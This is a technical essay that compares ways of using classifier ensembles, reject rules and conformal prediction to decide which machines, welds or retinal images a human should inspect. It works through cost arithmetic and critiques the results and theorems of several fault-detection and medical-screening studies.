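Precision is much easier to measure than recall in a working building. The operator can divide the faults found by the visits made, which here gives 31 ÷ 483, or 6.4%. This is a little below the true 8% because the technician overlooks some faults. Recall also depends on the 21 faults in machines that nobody visits. To estimate that number, the operator would have to inspect a random sample of the other 9,181 machines, and 500 visits would turn up about one fault.

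### The same machines as a lower threshold

The main objection to the scheme is that using MEAN as the uncertainty score only lowers the detection threshold, because MEAN ranks the "normal" verdicts by their average output ȳ. A case is on the list if 1 − τ + ȳ > ũ. Technicians also visit the alarms, so they visit every case with ȳ above ũ + τ − 1. With τ = 0.5 and ũ = 0.8, for example, they visit every case with ȳ above 0.3.

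In the invented example, an operator could ignore uncertainty and lower the threshold until 819 machines raised an alarm. If the 8% precision came from MEAN, these would be the same 819 machines. The miss rate would fall from 30% to 10.5%, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 2% to 6.5%. Entropy gives the same result whenever τ is 0.5 or less.

A separate list is still of some use because technicians can visit the alarms first and the operator can track the two groups separately. Averaging the outputs of several classifiers may also give a better score than using just one. But neither benefit comes from knowing how uncertain the ensemble is.

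Only a measure of disagreement, such as VAR, the KL score or a count of votes, can select different machines from those a lower threshold would add, and only if the ensemble members give graded scores instead of votes of 0 and 1. A fair test compares the disagreement measure with the same ensemble at a lower threshold that produces the same number of visits. Jin and colleagues' baseline had no extra inspections, so even a random list would look like an improvement. Their comparison of VAR with MEAN is more informative, because using MEAN is equivalent to lowering the threshold. VAR generally found fewer of the missed faults than MEAN did. Combining the two lists, with no limit on the total length, was hardly better than using MEAN alone.

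They also gave a theoretical argument for MEAN. They assumed that the members' outputs for each case follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, and that α + β has the same value c for every case. The average is then μ = α/c and the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + c). For averages below 0.5, the variance rises with the average, so MEAN and VAR would rank the cases identically if the ensemble were infinitely large. With a finite ensemble, the expected gap between two cases is larger under MEAN, so they conclude that MEAN is less likely to rank the two cases in the wrong order.

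The conclusion may well be right, but the argument supports it only weakly. The theorem gives only upper limits on the chance of a wrong order, and a larger gap helps only if the noise is not larger too. Assuming a constant α + β also makes the spread a function of the average, which removes the situation in which disagreement could matter. To match the averages and variances of the earlier cases A (five similar scores) and B (one high score among low ones), α + β would have to be about 960 for case A and 0.26 for case B.

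Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) tested the objection more directly in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, using simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members and a review budget of 10%. Ranking by disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than ranking by the entropy of the average. A score that combined the average with the spread gained at most 3.7 points over entropy. If the largest gain carried over to the 60 missed faults in the example, technicians would find about two more faults in the same number of visits. For ensembles that average their logits, Bernardino and Aparicio also proved that, once the average is known, the spread can change the estimated chance of an error only by an amount bounded in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of members. Disagreement can therefore add less information as the ensemble grows.

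Results on real data support the same conclusion. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) studies models that predict a quantity and a range around it. On 18 of 20 datasets, disagreement between five models was a worse guide to large errors than the width of the ensemble's predicted range. *probly* (2026), a software library with a benchmark of uncertainty methods, uses total uncertainty to decide which predictions to reject, in line with other recent work.

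The case for using disagreement is stronger when the inputs are unfamiliar. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), the confidence of the averaged prediction was better at catching errors on familiar data, while disagreement was better at recognising inputs from outside the training data. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) argues for using both. If the average gives the top class 90%, a person can trust the prediction when the members agree, but not when their outputs vary widely. The paper's score therefore divides the top class's lead by a measure of the members' spread. This is reasonable, though Bernardino and Aparicio's simulations suggest the gain on ordinary errors will be small.

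### When a visit is worth its cost

A review share caps the work but doesn't show whether the work is worthwhile. For that the operator needs three numbers besides the fault probability p: the cost of a visit, the cost of leaving a fault in place, and the technician's detection rate d, which is the chance that the technician recognises a fault that is there. A visit pays for itself on average if

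p × d × cost of a miss > cost of a visit

If a visit costs 200, a missed fault costs 20,000 and d is 0.8, the break-even probability of a fault is 200 ÷ (0.8 × 20,000), or 1.25%. A visit can therefore be worthwhile even when the machine is almost 99% likely to be healthy. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) similarly argues that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

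In the example, the 483 visits cost 96,600 and the 31 faults found save 620,000. Random visits would lose money, because only 0.62% of the "normal" verdicts are missed faults, half the break-even probability. The operator should stop at the case where p falls to the break-even value of 1.25%, or earlier if the technicians run out of time. The average precision of the list doesn't show where that point is. A list with 8% precision overall could have cases at 30% near the top and 0.5% at the bottom, where visits would cost more than they saved.

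Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. A likely mistake here is to count the price of the repair in the cost of missing a fault. If the operator will have to repair the fault eventually, the cost of a miss should include only what the delay adds, such as wasted energy, further damage and lost cooling.

Costs also vary between machines. Suppose a missed fault costs 100,000 in a data centre and 5,000 in a storage building. At a fault probability of 0.5%, a visit to the data centre saves 400 on average and is worth making. At 2%, a visit to the storage building saves only 80. An operator who ranked the two by uncertainty would visit the storage building first, even though the data centre visit saves more.

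### Chow's rule

The lower end of this rule is much older than ensembles. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best way for a pattern-recognition system to balance errors against rejections, which are cases it leaves undecided. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the modern form. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, where c is less than 0.5, the system should reject a case when its most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − c. With two classes and a fault probability of p, it should call the case normal if p < c, call it a fault if p > 1 − c, and reject it otherwise.

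If a visit costs 200 and a missed fault costs 20,000, c is 0.01, so Chow's rule would send a case to a person when the probability of a fault is at least 1%. The maintenance rule sets the threshold at 1.25% because it assumes the technician overlooks one fault in five. More recent rules model the expert's accuracy case by case. Chow's upper limit of 99% doesn't matter in maintenance, since a technician visits every alarm anyway.

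Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that two-class rejection is equivalent to two ordinary classification problems, with thresholds at c and 1 − c. The system therefore only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. This strengthens the objection about lower thresholds, at least as long as p is correct.

In practice, p is an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, recommend choosing the threshold from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The costs determine the slope of a straight line, and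 the best threshold is where that line touches the curve. The operator then relies on results observed on labelled data and does not have to assume that a score of 0.0125 means a probability of 1.25%.

Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish two types of rejection. Ambiguity rejection is for cases where the classes overlap or the model is too simple. Novelty rejection is for cases unlike the training data, where the estimate of p is least reliable.

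The share of faults in the training data is a predictable source of error. Laboratory recordings are usually full of faults, and working buildings are not. Elkan derives a correction that assumes the readings of faulty and healthy machines are otherwise the same in both places. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), it is:

corrected odds = original odds × (odds of a fault in the building ÷ odds of a fault in the training data)

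Suppose half the training cases were faulty, but only 2% of the machines in the building are. The odds of a fault must then be divided by 49. Case A's average of 0.40 becomes a probability of 1.3%, just above break-even, and case B's 0.23 becomes 0.6%, below it. Without the correction, both cases would seem to need an urgent visit. The correction keeps the cases in the same order but changes where the list should end.

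Jin and colleagues doubted that calibration matters much for fault detection, because the usual methods keep the cases in the same order. That holds if the operator calibrates the ensemble's average and reviews a fixed share of cases. But calibration does matter if the operator uses the cost rule, which requires accurate probabilities, or calibrates each member before averaging, which can change the order. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports that averaging two models improved the ranking by confidence but made the confidence values less accurate, because averaging pulls them towards the middle. An ensemble can therefore rank machines well for inspection but still be a poor guide to where the list should end.

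### Conformal prediction for weld defects

Conformal prediction sets thresholds from observed error rates. For every case it returns a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The operator first measures how badly the true label fits each labelled calibration case, usually as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. The cut-off is roughly the value that a share 1 − α of the calibration cases do not exceed. The set for a new case includes every label whose misfit is within the cut-off. The system can act on the label if the set contains exactly one, but the case is uncertain if the set contains both labels or neither.

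The guarantee holds on average across all cases, which is a problem when faults are rare. *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images* (Chen and Zeng, 2026) uses data in which good welds outnumber defective ones by about 45 to 1. A system could exclude the correct label for every defective weld and still include it for about 98% of all welds. The class-conditional version avoids this by setting a separate cut-off for each class. With n calibration cases in a class, the cut-off is the k-th smallest misfit, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

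Setting a separate cut-off for each class requires enough examples of each class. Chen and Zeng had 49 defective welds for calibration and used about half of them to set the cut-off. With 24 welds and α = 10%, k is 23, so the cut-off is the second-largest misfit. With α below 4%, k is 25, but there are only 24 welds. The only safe choice then is to keep the label "defective" for every weld, which gives the inspector no information. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes the same problem in industrial inspection and controls the risk on average over groups of items instead. In *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026), which applies class-by-class cut-offs to defects on silicon wafers, stricter requirements also leave more labels undecided.

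With two classes, both cut-offs apply to the same probability, p, that a weld is defective. The weld's prediction set includes "defective" if p is above one value and "good" if p is below another. Class-conditional conformal prediction therefore sets two thresholds on p, as Chow's rule does, but it chooses them by error rates instead of costs, and it cannot change the order of the cases.

Chen and Zeng added a step that weighs costs. If the conformal step leaves one label, their system accepts it. Otherwise, it compares the expected costs of passing the weld, rejecting it and asking a person, using costs from a public competition. A missed defect costs 3,000 and a false alarm costs 30. A review costs 20 for a good weld and 41 for a defective one. With these costs, asking a person is cheapest when the probability of a defect is between about 0.7% and 41%.

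The test used 4,552 welds, 100 of them defective, and two versions of one neural network. The weighted version, whose training gave extra weight to the rare defects, caught 91% of them on its own, and the unweighted version caught 50%. The table gives the average cost per weld at the normal review cost and at ten times that cost.

| Method | Weighted, normal | Weighted, ×10 | Unweighted, normal | Unweighted, ×10 |
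|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 7.49 | 7.49 | 33.85 | 33.85 |
| Lowest expected cost | 9.15 | 10.50 | 9.44 | 11.28 |
| Conformal | 5.28 | 17.12 | 7.98 | 23.36 |
| Class-conditional conformal | 5.87 | 17.46 | 7.96 | 15.58 |
| Conformal, then cost | 5.37 | 5.87 | 9.44 | 11.28 |
| Class-conditional, then cost | 5.89 | 6.49 | 9.21 | 9.59 |

At the normal review cost, the conformal methods were cheapest without the cost step. The full method, in the last row, was cheapest only with the weaker network and expensive reviews. Many of the differences are small. One missed defect adds 0.66 (3,000 ÷ 4,552) to the average cost, more than the gap between the four conformal methods on the weighted network at the normal review cost.

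The weaker network's results show why the class-conditional version matters. When reviews were expensive, ordinary conformal prediction labelled only 7% of the defects outright as defective, while the class-conditional version labelled 87%. Ordinary conformal prediction must have sent most of its other 93% to review as uncertain, because missing them would have cost about 61 per weld.

When the cost of a review was multiplied by ten, both methods with a cost step sent no welds to a person. A review then costs at least 200, while rejecting a weld costs at most 30, so the system rejects any doubtful weld. This makes sense in a factory that can discard or redo a weld cheaply. For a chiller, an alarm leads to a visit by the same technician who would do the review, so raising an alarm instead of requesting a review wouldn't save the cost of the visit.

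Chen and Zeng also found that temperature scaling worsened decisions based on expected cost, by an average of 0.63 per weld. They suggest that a single correction for all cases mostly fits the many good welds and distorts the probabilities of the few defective ones. Their method assumes that the reviewer is always right, and its statistical guarantee covers only the conformal step.

### An extra output for abstaining

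Another approach trains the classifier itself to abstain. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, gave a single neural network one more output than there are classes. Training maximises the average of

log(k × probability of the true class + probability of abstaining)

The method works like a bet in which the network divides one unit of money between the classes and a reserve. The network gets back k times what it bet on the true class, loses what it bet on the other classes, and keeps the reserve. With C classes, k has to lie between 1 and C. If k is below 1, no bet can make a profit, so the best policy is always to abstain. If k is above C, even an equal bet on every class makes a profit, so the network never needs to abstain.

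The paper's main data are 266,170 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about problems with medical devices, not factory inspections as its title suggests. The task was to infer from the text whether the outcome was a malfunction, an injury, a serious injury or a death. The network's accuracy was 94.7% without abstention, and 97.2% on the remaining reports when it abstained on 10%.

Out of 1,000 reports, that means about 53 errors without abstention and 25 among the 900 reports the network kept. If both versions of the network made similar mistakes, the 100 deferred reports contained about 28 errors, compared with about five in a random 100. The gain depends on somebody judging those 100 reports correctly, which the study did not test because it had no human reviewers.

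The researchers also tested artificial data about soldering defects, with three classes and six process measurements. Abstaining on somewhat under 10% of cases raised accuracy from 95.1% to 98.2%. When they made the classes overlap more, accuracy rose less, from 87.6% to 89.9%. At 10% abstention, about a third of the deferred cases were errors in both tests, so precision alone would not distinguish them. But the harder test had many more errors, so deferring 10% of cases caught about 27% of them, compared with about 66% in the easier test.

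The word "epistemic" in the title is also doubtful, because it refers to uncertainty from missing knowledge. The paper's theorems show that the network should abstain even when it is given the true probabilities, if they are close enough to equal, and that uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. Nothing in the training objective makes the network abstain on a kind of fault that the training data lacked. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the rarest outcome, death, which made up only 0.7% of the reports. Some reports describe the same event in slightly different words, so near-copies may have been in both the training and the test data.

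### Learning the rule from the ensemble's errors

The remaining approach keeps the ensemble and trains a second, much smaller model to predict when the ensemble is wrong. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) did this for medical images in *DEGRE*. They ran an ensemble of three or five networks on labelled images held back from training and recorded its errors. They then trained a gating network to estimate the probability of an error from two inputs, which the paper calls confidence and disagreement. A case goes to a doctor if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The operator can tune this threshold to a target accuracy and a target share of rejected cases, which the researchers set at 99% and 5%.

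They measured success by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. They report that this area was 68% smaller across twelve sets of scans and X-rays than for a standard ensemble that rejects cases by confidence. On one set of brain scans, it fell from 0.022 to 0.004 with five networks.

These gains are large, but it isn't clear that they come from disagreement. The paper's summary describes disagreement as variance, but its formula is the entropy of the average prediction, which doesn't measure how much the individual predictions differ. With two classes, such as bleeding or no bleeding, confidence and entropy are both functions of that average, so the gating network in effect has one input. If its estimate of the error probability falls as confidence rises, it ranks the cases in the same order as the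 standard method, and the area cannot change. Either the researchers' program used a different formula from the paper, or the gain on two-class tasks came from something else, such as the gating network assigning some high confidence scores a higher error probability than some lower ones.

Some of the tests were also very small. The percentages for one set of head scans are consistent with a test set of just 30 images, on which the five-network ensemble made three errors. The standard method rejected five images and DEGRE rejected two, and each method caught one error. In a separate comparison, using a fixed formula to add disagreement improved the results on the head scans but worsened them on lung scans of COVID-19 patients.

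A learned rule is still promising. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, a rule that the model learned during training selected reliable predictions better than ensemble disagreement did on all 20 datasets. Such a rule would be hard to train for maintenance because it needs examples of "normal" verdicts that turned out to be faults, and an operator who inspects only alarms has none. Technicians using the list in the invented example would find 31 such faults, but only among machines that the old rule had selected, so a new rule trained on them would learn little about the faults that the old one missed. The operator would also need to inspect some machines at random, and most of those visits would find nothing.

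## Catching mild faults

The Berkeley group designed the scheme for mild faults and ran most of its tests on the RP-1043 chiller. In 2019 the group asked whether uncertainty could reveal mild faults at all, and in 2020 it compared ways of measuring uncertainty.

The RP-1043 engineers introduced eight kinds of fault into the 90-ton (316-kilowatt) chiller and ran each one under 27 combinations of cooling load and water temperature. The group used six of these faults: reduced water flow through the condenser, reduced water flow through the evaporator, a refrigerant leak, too much refrigerant, a fouled condenser, and nitrogen in the refrigerant. It left out excess oil and a faulty expansion valve because an earlier study by Reddy had found problems with those recordings.

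Jin's doctoral dissertation, *Incipient Anomaly Detection with Ensemble Learning* (2020), divides about 125,000 readings between training and testing. The results are less certain than that number suggests, because the readings all come from one machine and cover only 648 different faulty situations (six faults at four severities under 27 conditions). The data also include only readings from steady running, and two such readings taken ten seconds apart are nearly identical.

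### Dropout on a chiller, 2019

In the first experiment, Jin and colleagues trained a neural network on healthy readings and on the most severe faults (SL4). The network had four hidden layers of 20 units each and seven outputs, one for "normal" and one for each fault. They ran every test reading through the network 100 times, and each hidden unit had a 10% chance of being switched off on each run.

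The researchers chose the 10% rate by raising it from zero until predictions on familiar data began to worsen quickly. They couldn't pick the rate that revealed the most mild faults, because they assumed the operator had no examples of them.

Both this network and an ordinary one without dropout recognised the SL4 faults. At SL3, both identified reduced water flow and excess refrigerant with confidence, but their predictions for leaks and fouling were split between "normal" and the correct fault. At SL1, both misclassified every fault, often with high confidence.

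The dropout network's outputs varied between runs on these mild faults, though. With slightly too much refrigerant, for example, its average output strongly favored "normal", but its outputs for "normal" and "too much refrigerant" both changed a lot from run to run.

Jin and colleagues used this variation to shortlist possible states for each mild fault. The ordinary network's shortlist contained every state with a probability above 20%. The dropout network's shortlist also included any state that accounted for more than 10% of the variation. The true fault was on the dropout shortlist for all 12 combinations of fault and mild severity (SL1 or SL2), but on the ordinary shortlist for only two.

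Part of that difference comes from the dropout shortlists being longer. They had two to four of the seven possible states, while most of the ordinary ones had only one. But random shortlists of the same length as the dropout ones would have included the true fault in only between four and five of the 12 cases, while the dropout shortlists included it in all 12.

The gap between the networks is narrower if the goal is only to decide whether to send a technician, because it then doesn't matter much whether the software identifies the right fault, as long as it identifies one. The ordinary network's shortlist included a fault, correct or not, in five of the 12 cases. The dropout network's shortlist included one in all 12, but it also included "normal" for every SL1 fault.

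Jin and colleagues report that the outputs for healthy readings varied little, but they don't give the false-alarm rate, which is the share of healthy readings that would have had a fault on their shortlist. The experiment is good evidence that the spread contains information about mild faults, but it can't show how many wasted visits an operator would have to pay for.

### Adding disagreement to the average

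In their 2020 study of intermediate-severity faults, Jin and colleagues again trained on healthy readings and SL4 faults and tested on SL1 to SL3, this time to see whether using disagreement would improve the diagnosis itself. Their MEAN-STD score adds the standard deviation to the average for each fault and subtracts it from the average for "normal", so the ensemble is less likely to classify a machine as healthy when its members disagree.

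The researchers built tens of thousands of models with different settings, including ensembles of up to 64 trees or networks. For the chiller, they took the models with a false-alarm rate below 1% on the training data and compared the 100 best of each kind.

The researchers suggest that MEAN-STD barely improved detection because the average already reflects most of the disagreement. This is plausible, since high fault scores from a few members raise the average as well as the spread. MEAN-STD helped mainly with diagnosis. With 64 trees, the true fault was among the two highest-scoring states for almost 60% of SL1 readings.

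The choice of threshold made a bigger difference to detection. The usual rule picks whichever state has the highest score. The alternative is to set a cut-off on the score for "normal" by choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate. With large tree ensembles, this improved the detection of faults milder than SL4 by about 15% on the chiller. On a second dataset the gain was about 35%. (That dataset contained chemical measurements of Portuguese white wines, with highly rated wines standing in for healthy machines and poor ones for severe faults.)

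Under the usual rule, larger ensembles caught fewer of the mildest faults (SL1). Jin and colleagues attribute this to weak members. When they kept only members with training error below 2%, the smaller ensemble caught more SL1 faults than the full ensemble of 64.

The ensemble may also miss mild faults because it chooses the class with the highest average probability. Suppose its members average 40% for "normal", 30% for a leak and 30% for fouling. The combined probability of a fault is 60%, but "normal" has the highest single score, so no alarm sounds. A single tree would more often have predicted a fault. An operator who only needs to know whether something is wrong can avoid this problem by adding up the fault probabilities, or by training on just two classes, normal and faulty.

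The same study casts some doubt on the 2019 dropout method. The runs of a dropout network all detected nearly the same SL1 faults, so adding runs barely improved detection. Dropout networks performed slightly worse than ensembles of separately trained members, although they took less work to train.

Jin and colleagues also tried autoencoders, which learn from healthy readings alone. The autoencoders caught about half of the SL1 faults, roughly as many as the classifiers did, but far fewer of the SL2 to SL4 faults. Training on severe faults therefore helps a classifier recognise moderate ones, but seems to help much less with the mildest.

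### The main chiller study

The experiments described so far had no mild faults in the training data. In the main study, published in August 2020, Jin and colleagues included 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the mild (SL1 and SL2) training readings and always kept the severe ones. They put all six faults into one "fault" class and compared single classifiers with ensembles of 5 to 25 decision trees (8 to 20 levels deep) or neural networks (two to five layers).

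The published results are box plots, which show the direction of the findings more clearly than their size. The miss rate for severe faults (SL3 and SL4) was close to zero, although some single decision trees did worse, as Jin notes in his dissertation. An inspection list could therefore add almost nothing for severe faults and was useful only at SL1 and SL2.

At those levels, classifiers with a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2% missed many faults, and they missed fewer when allowed more false alarms. Ensembles of 25 did better than single classifiers, with much of the improvement coming from the first five members. Tree ensembles kept improving noticeably beyond that, but network ensembles gained little, probably because a single network is a much stronger classifier than a single tree. An operator who uses networks may not need more than five members.

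Even a small share of mild faults in the training data greatly improved detection. This may be the most useful result for an operator, who could find more faults without extra visits by improving the training data. Every mild fault that a technician confirms could become a training example.

The average score found more of the missed faults than disagreement did. It also had higher false-negative precision, so its advantage did not come only from flagging more machines.

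Neither measure worked as well at SL1 as at SL2. Jin and colleagues explain that the members' boundaries run through the SL2 readings, so the members disagree about them. The SL1 readings lie so close to the healthy ones that nearly every boundary leaves them on the healthy side, so the members wrongly agree that the machine is healthy. Their remedy is to lower the threshold, which moves all the boundaries closer to the healthy readings but causes more false alarms.

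One-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around healthy readings and flag anything outside it as suspicious, missed more faults than the classifiers at every severity. Combining several one-class models hardly helped.

### Figures from eye screening

The group's study of diabetic retinopathy has much fuller tables. Tan and colleagues used 88,702 photographs of retinas, 58,125 for development and 30,577 for testing. Doctors grade the disease from SL0 (none) to SL4 (the most advanced). The software had to find the patients who needed a referral, meaning those at SL2 or above. Mild disease (SL1) counted as negative, so a missed case here is a patient with at least moderate disease whom the software cleared.

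The table below is for stacking ensembles of ten networks, with only 20% of the SL1 and SL2 images kept in training. The counts are averages over several ensembles, rounded to whole images.

| Nominal review share | Flagged by MEAN | Missed cases found | Precision | Flagged by VAR | Missed cases found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 581 | 286 | 49% | 472 | 175 | 37% |
| 2% | 1,088 | 459 | 42% | 924 | 323 | 35% |
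| 5% | 2,285 | 820 | 36% | 2,162 | 670 | 31% |
| 10% | 3,843 | 1,164 | 30% | 3,769 | 1,011 | 27% |
| 15% | 5,169 | 1,402 | 27% | 5,107 | 1,239 | 24% |

At a review share of 5%, the average score reduced missed cases by 29%, from about 2,705 to 1,918, and disagreement reduced them by 26%. The paper's text gives 1,918 as the size of the decrease, but a supplementary table shows that it is the number of cases still missed, so the decrease was about 787. That decrease should equal the number of missed cases on the list, but the list contained 820. For disagreement, the decrease was 707 and the list contained 670. These discrepancies are too small to affect the overall result.

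Although the nominal rate was 5%, the 2,285 flagged images are 7.5% of all the test images and an even larger share of those that the software cleared. The researchers probably set the cut-off using the development images, and a larger share of the test images exceeded it. A clinic that had planned for 5% would have had too few doctors.

With a precision of 36%, a doctor who checked the 2,285 cleared images on the list would have found about 820 missed cases. About 19% of the whole collection needed a referral. If the same was true of the test images, the software missed nearly half of the patients it should have referred, and about one in ten cleared images was a missed case. Checking 2,285 cleared images at random would then have found about 230 missed cases. Ranking by the average score picks the same images as a lower threshold would, so the clinic could have had the same result by lowering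 the threshold to refer 2,285 more patients.

Precision falls steadily down the list. About half of the first 581 images are missed cases, compared with 18% of the images that the average score adds between the 10% and 15% rows. That 18% is still nearly twice the rate from random checking, so a clinic with enough doctors would have good reason to continue down the list.

At a review share of 5%, the average-score and disagreement lists together contained 2,569 images, 877 of them missed cases. More than four fifths of the images on the average-score list were therefore also on the disagreement list. By subtraction, about 408 images were only on the average-score list, and about half of these were missed cases. About 284 were only on the disagreement list, and 20% of these were missed cases. Among the next images on the average-score list, down to the 10% row, 22% were missed cases, so adding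 the images that only disagreement picked out was no better than reading further down the average-score list.

Using several networks mattered more than the choice of formula for ranking images by uncertainty. Moderate disease makes up about 15% of the collection, but it made up 73% of the most uncertain 5% of images when the researchers ranked them by the ensemble's average score, and 67% when they ranked them by disagreement. With a single network, it made up only 22%, and most of its most uncertain images showed healthy eyes.

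Tan and colleagues repeated the test with more of the SL1 and SL2 images in training. The precision figures below are again for a nominal review share of 5%.

| Share of SL1 and SL2 images kept | Missed cases before review | Precision of MEAN | Precision of VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,705 | 35.9% | 31.0% |
| 40% | 2,368 | 34.8% | 29.7% |
| 60% | 2,392 | 36.1% | 28.8% |
| 80% | 2,251 | 32.7% | 25.1% |
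| 100% | 2,200 | 37.8% | 26.4% |

Going from 20% to 100% removed about 505 missed cases before any doctor looked at an extra image. Two thirds of that reduction came from the step from 20% to 40%. If the false-alarm rate stayed about the same, that step was a little over 40% as useful as reviewing 2,285 images. A clinic only has to collect the labelled early cases once.

Disagreement also became less useful as the training data improved. Its precision was 5 percentage points below that of the average score with 20% of the images and 11 points below with all of them. This fits the idea that disagreement reflects gaps in the training data, so when there are fewer gaps, less of the disagreement corresponds to real mistakes. Disagreement may even have higher precision than the average score for fault types absent from training, which Tan and colleagues tested separately.

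On a second collection of 1,748 images, 68 of the 104 images on the average-score list were missed cases, and the number of missed cases fell from about 219 to 161. The networks had never trained on images from this collection, so the method isn't limited to one source of photographs. These figures, too, are for networks trained with 20% of the SL1 and SL2 images. For larger shares, the paper's tables for this collection contradict each other.

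The results for dropout and test-time augmentation are also inconsistent, even on the main collection. At a review share of 5%, dropout finds 468 missed cases in one table, but in another the number of missed cases falls by only 59. For augmentation, the figures are 628 and 74. Tan and colleagues conclude that stacking ensembles are much better than both methods, but the size of the difference can't be determined from these rows.

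### A theorem in favour of the average

Jin and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both use a theorem about beta distributions to support the average score. The theorem assumes that the ensemble members' outputs for a case are independent draws from a beta distribution, and that α + β equals the same constant, c, for every case. In this model, a higher average, μ, represents a more severe fault.

Take two "normal" verdicts, a healthier case with average μ₁ and a more suspicious one with average μ₂, where μ₁ < μ₂ ≤ 0.5. A good measure should give the second case the higher score. The expected gap between their scores is

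- for the average score: μ₂ − μ₁
- for disagreement: (μ₂ − μ₁)(1 − μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ (1 + c)

Both gaps are positive, and the second is smaller because it equals the first multiplied by a number below 1. The proof then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its expected value. Applied to the gap, it gives

chance of a wrong order ≤ variance of the gap ÷ (expected gap)²

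The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of members. The researchers conclude that the average score is less likely to put the two cases in the wrong order because it has the larger expected gap.

The argument is flawed because the two gaps are on different scales. Multiplying every variance by 1,000 would make the gap for disagreement the larger one without changing the ranking or any of the mistakes in it. The size of each gap matters only relative to its own random variation.

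Direct calculation can supply the missing result for particular cases. Suppose the two averages are 0.2 and 0.4, α + β is 10 and the ensemble has ten members. The variance of a single member's output is μ(1 − μ) ÷ 11, where μ is the average, which gives 0.0145 and 0.0218. Adding these variances, dividing by ten and taking the square root gives 0.060, the standard error of the difference in average score. The standard error for disagreement comes from a longer formula that uses the fourth powers of the deviations.

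| | Average score | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | 0.2 | 0.0073 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| Gap ÷ standard error | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Approximate chance of a wrong order | 0.05% | 27% |

The average score is far more reliable in this example. It would put the two cases in the wrong order about once in 2,000 attempts, and disagreement would do so more than once in four. Disagreement would need about 270 members to match what the average score achieves with ten. (The inequality in the theorem gives limits of 9% for the average score and about 270% for disagreement. Since no probability exceeds 100%, the second limit is empty.)

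Disagreement is poor at catching mild faults for two reasons. First, a variance estimated from ten outputs is much noisier than their average. Second, the expected variance is proportional to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average output. This rises by only 4% as μ goes from 0.4 to 0.5, so disagreement can hardly separate the machines that most need inspection.

The researchers' conclusion is right if their assumption is. To check the assumption, they plotted the members' outputs for selected cases at each severity and fitted a beta curve to each plot. A good fit shows that a beta distribution can describe the outputs for one case, but not that α + β is the same for every case, which is the condition under which disagreement adds no information. The members' outputs also aren't fully independent, because their training data overlap.

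The experiments are better evidence than the theorem because they don't depend on any assumption about the shape of the outputs. The average score did better in both the chiller and the eye experiments.

### Technicians who never err

None of these studies included a technician or a doctor. Every reduction in missed faults they report assumes an inspector who always tells faulty machines from healthy ones.

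The 29% reduction in missed cases in the eye study would require a perfect doctor. A doctor who recognised 80% of the missed cases on the list would reduce the total by 23%, and one who recognised 60% would reduce it by 17%. The list also contained 1,465 images that were not missed cases, and a doctor who wrongly referred 5% of these would add about 73 false alarms.

The assumption that a technician can identify the fault is weakest for mild faults, which are on the list because their readings look almost normal. A technician who sees only the same sixteen measurements as the software has the same difficulty, but one who visits the chiller can check more. With a flow meter and the design figures, for example, the technician can see that a flow of 243 gallons a minute is below the intended 270. A small leak is harder to confirm, since the technician may have to remove the refrigerant and weigh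 it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* starts from a more realistic assumption.

The 2026 paper models a person who never sees the true state and must decide using their own information and the AI's signal. In maintenance, this means a visit is useful only for what the technician can learn on site that the sensors have not already recorded.

Imperfect inspectors could also change which measure looks better. In the eye study, the average score beat disagreement by only 29% to 26%. If doctors recognised 90% of the missed cases on the average-score list and all of those on the disagreement list, the difference would vanish. This is plausible because the average score favours images that all the networks are unsure about, and doctors may well find the same images ambiguous.

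## Faults and conditions absent from the training data

An unseen fault may be a type that nobody recorded, or a familiar fault in a machine running at a new speed or load. It can lie anywhere relative to the training data, whereas a mild fault usually lies between the healthy and severe cases, and so near the decision boundary of at least some members. In the Berkeley group's 2020 tests, disagreement found more of the unseen faults than the average score did, while the average score found more of the mild ones. But all the members can miss the same unseen fault, and then neither measure flags it for inspection.

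### Shared blind spots

Training determines a classifier's output for cases like those in the training data and leaves it largely free elsewhere. In an invented example, three members judge a chiller from two readings, a water temperature t and the condenser pressure p, both measured as departures from their usual values. Each member computes

z = −3 + 2t + bp

and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The faults in the training data all changed the temperature and left the pressure alone, so p was always 0. The weight b therefore had no effect on the training errors, and training left it at its random starting value, which was −1, 0 and 1 for the three members. All three give identical scores to every training case.

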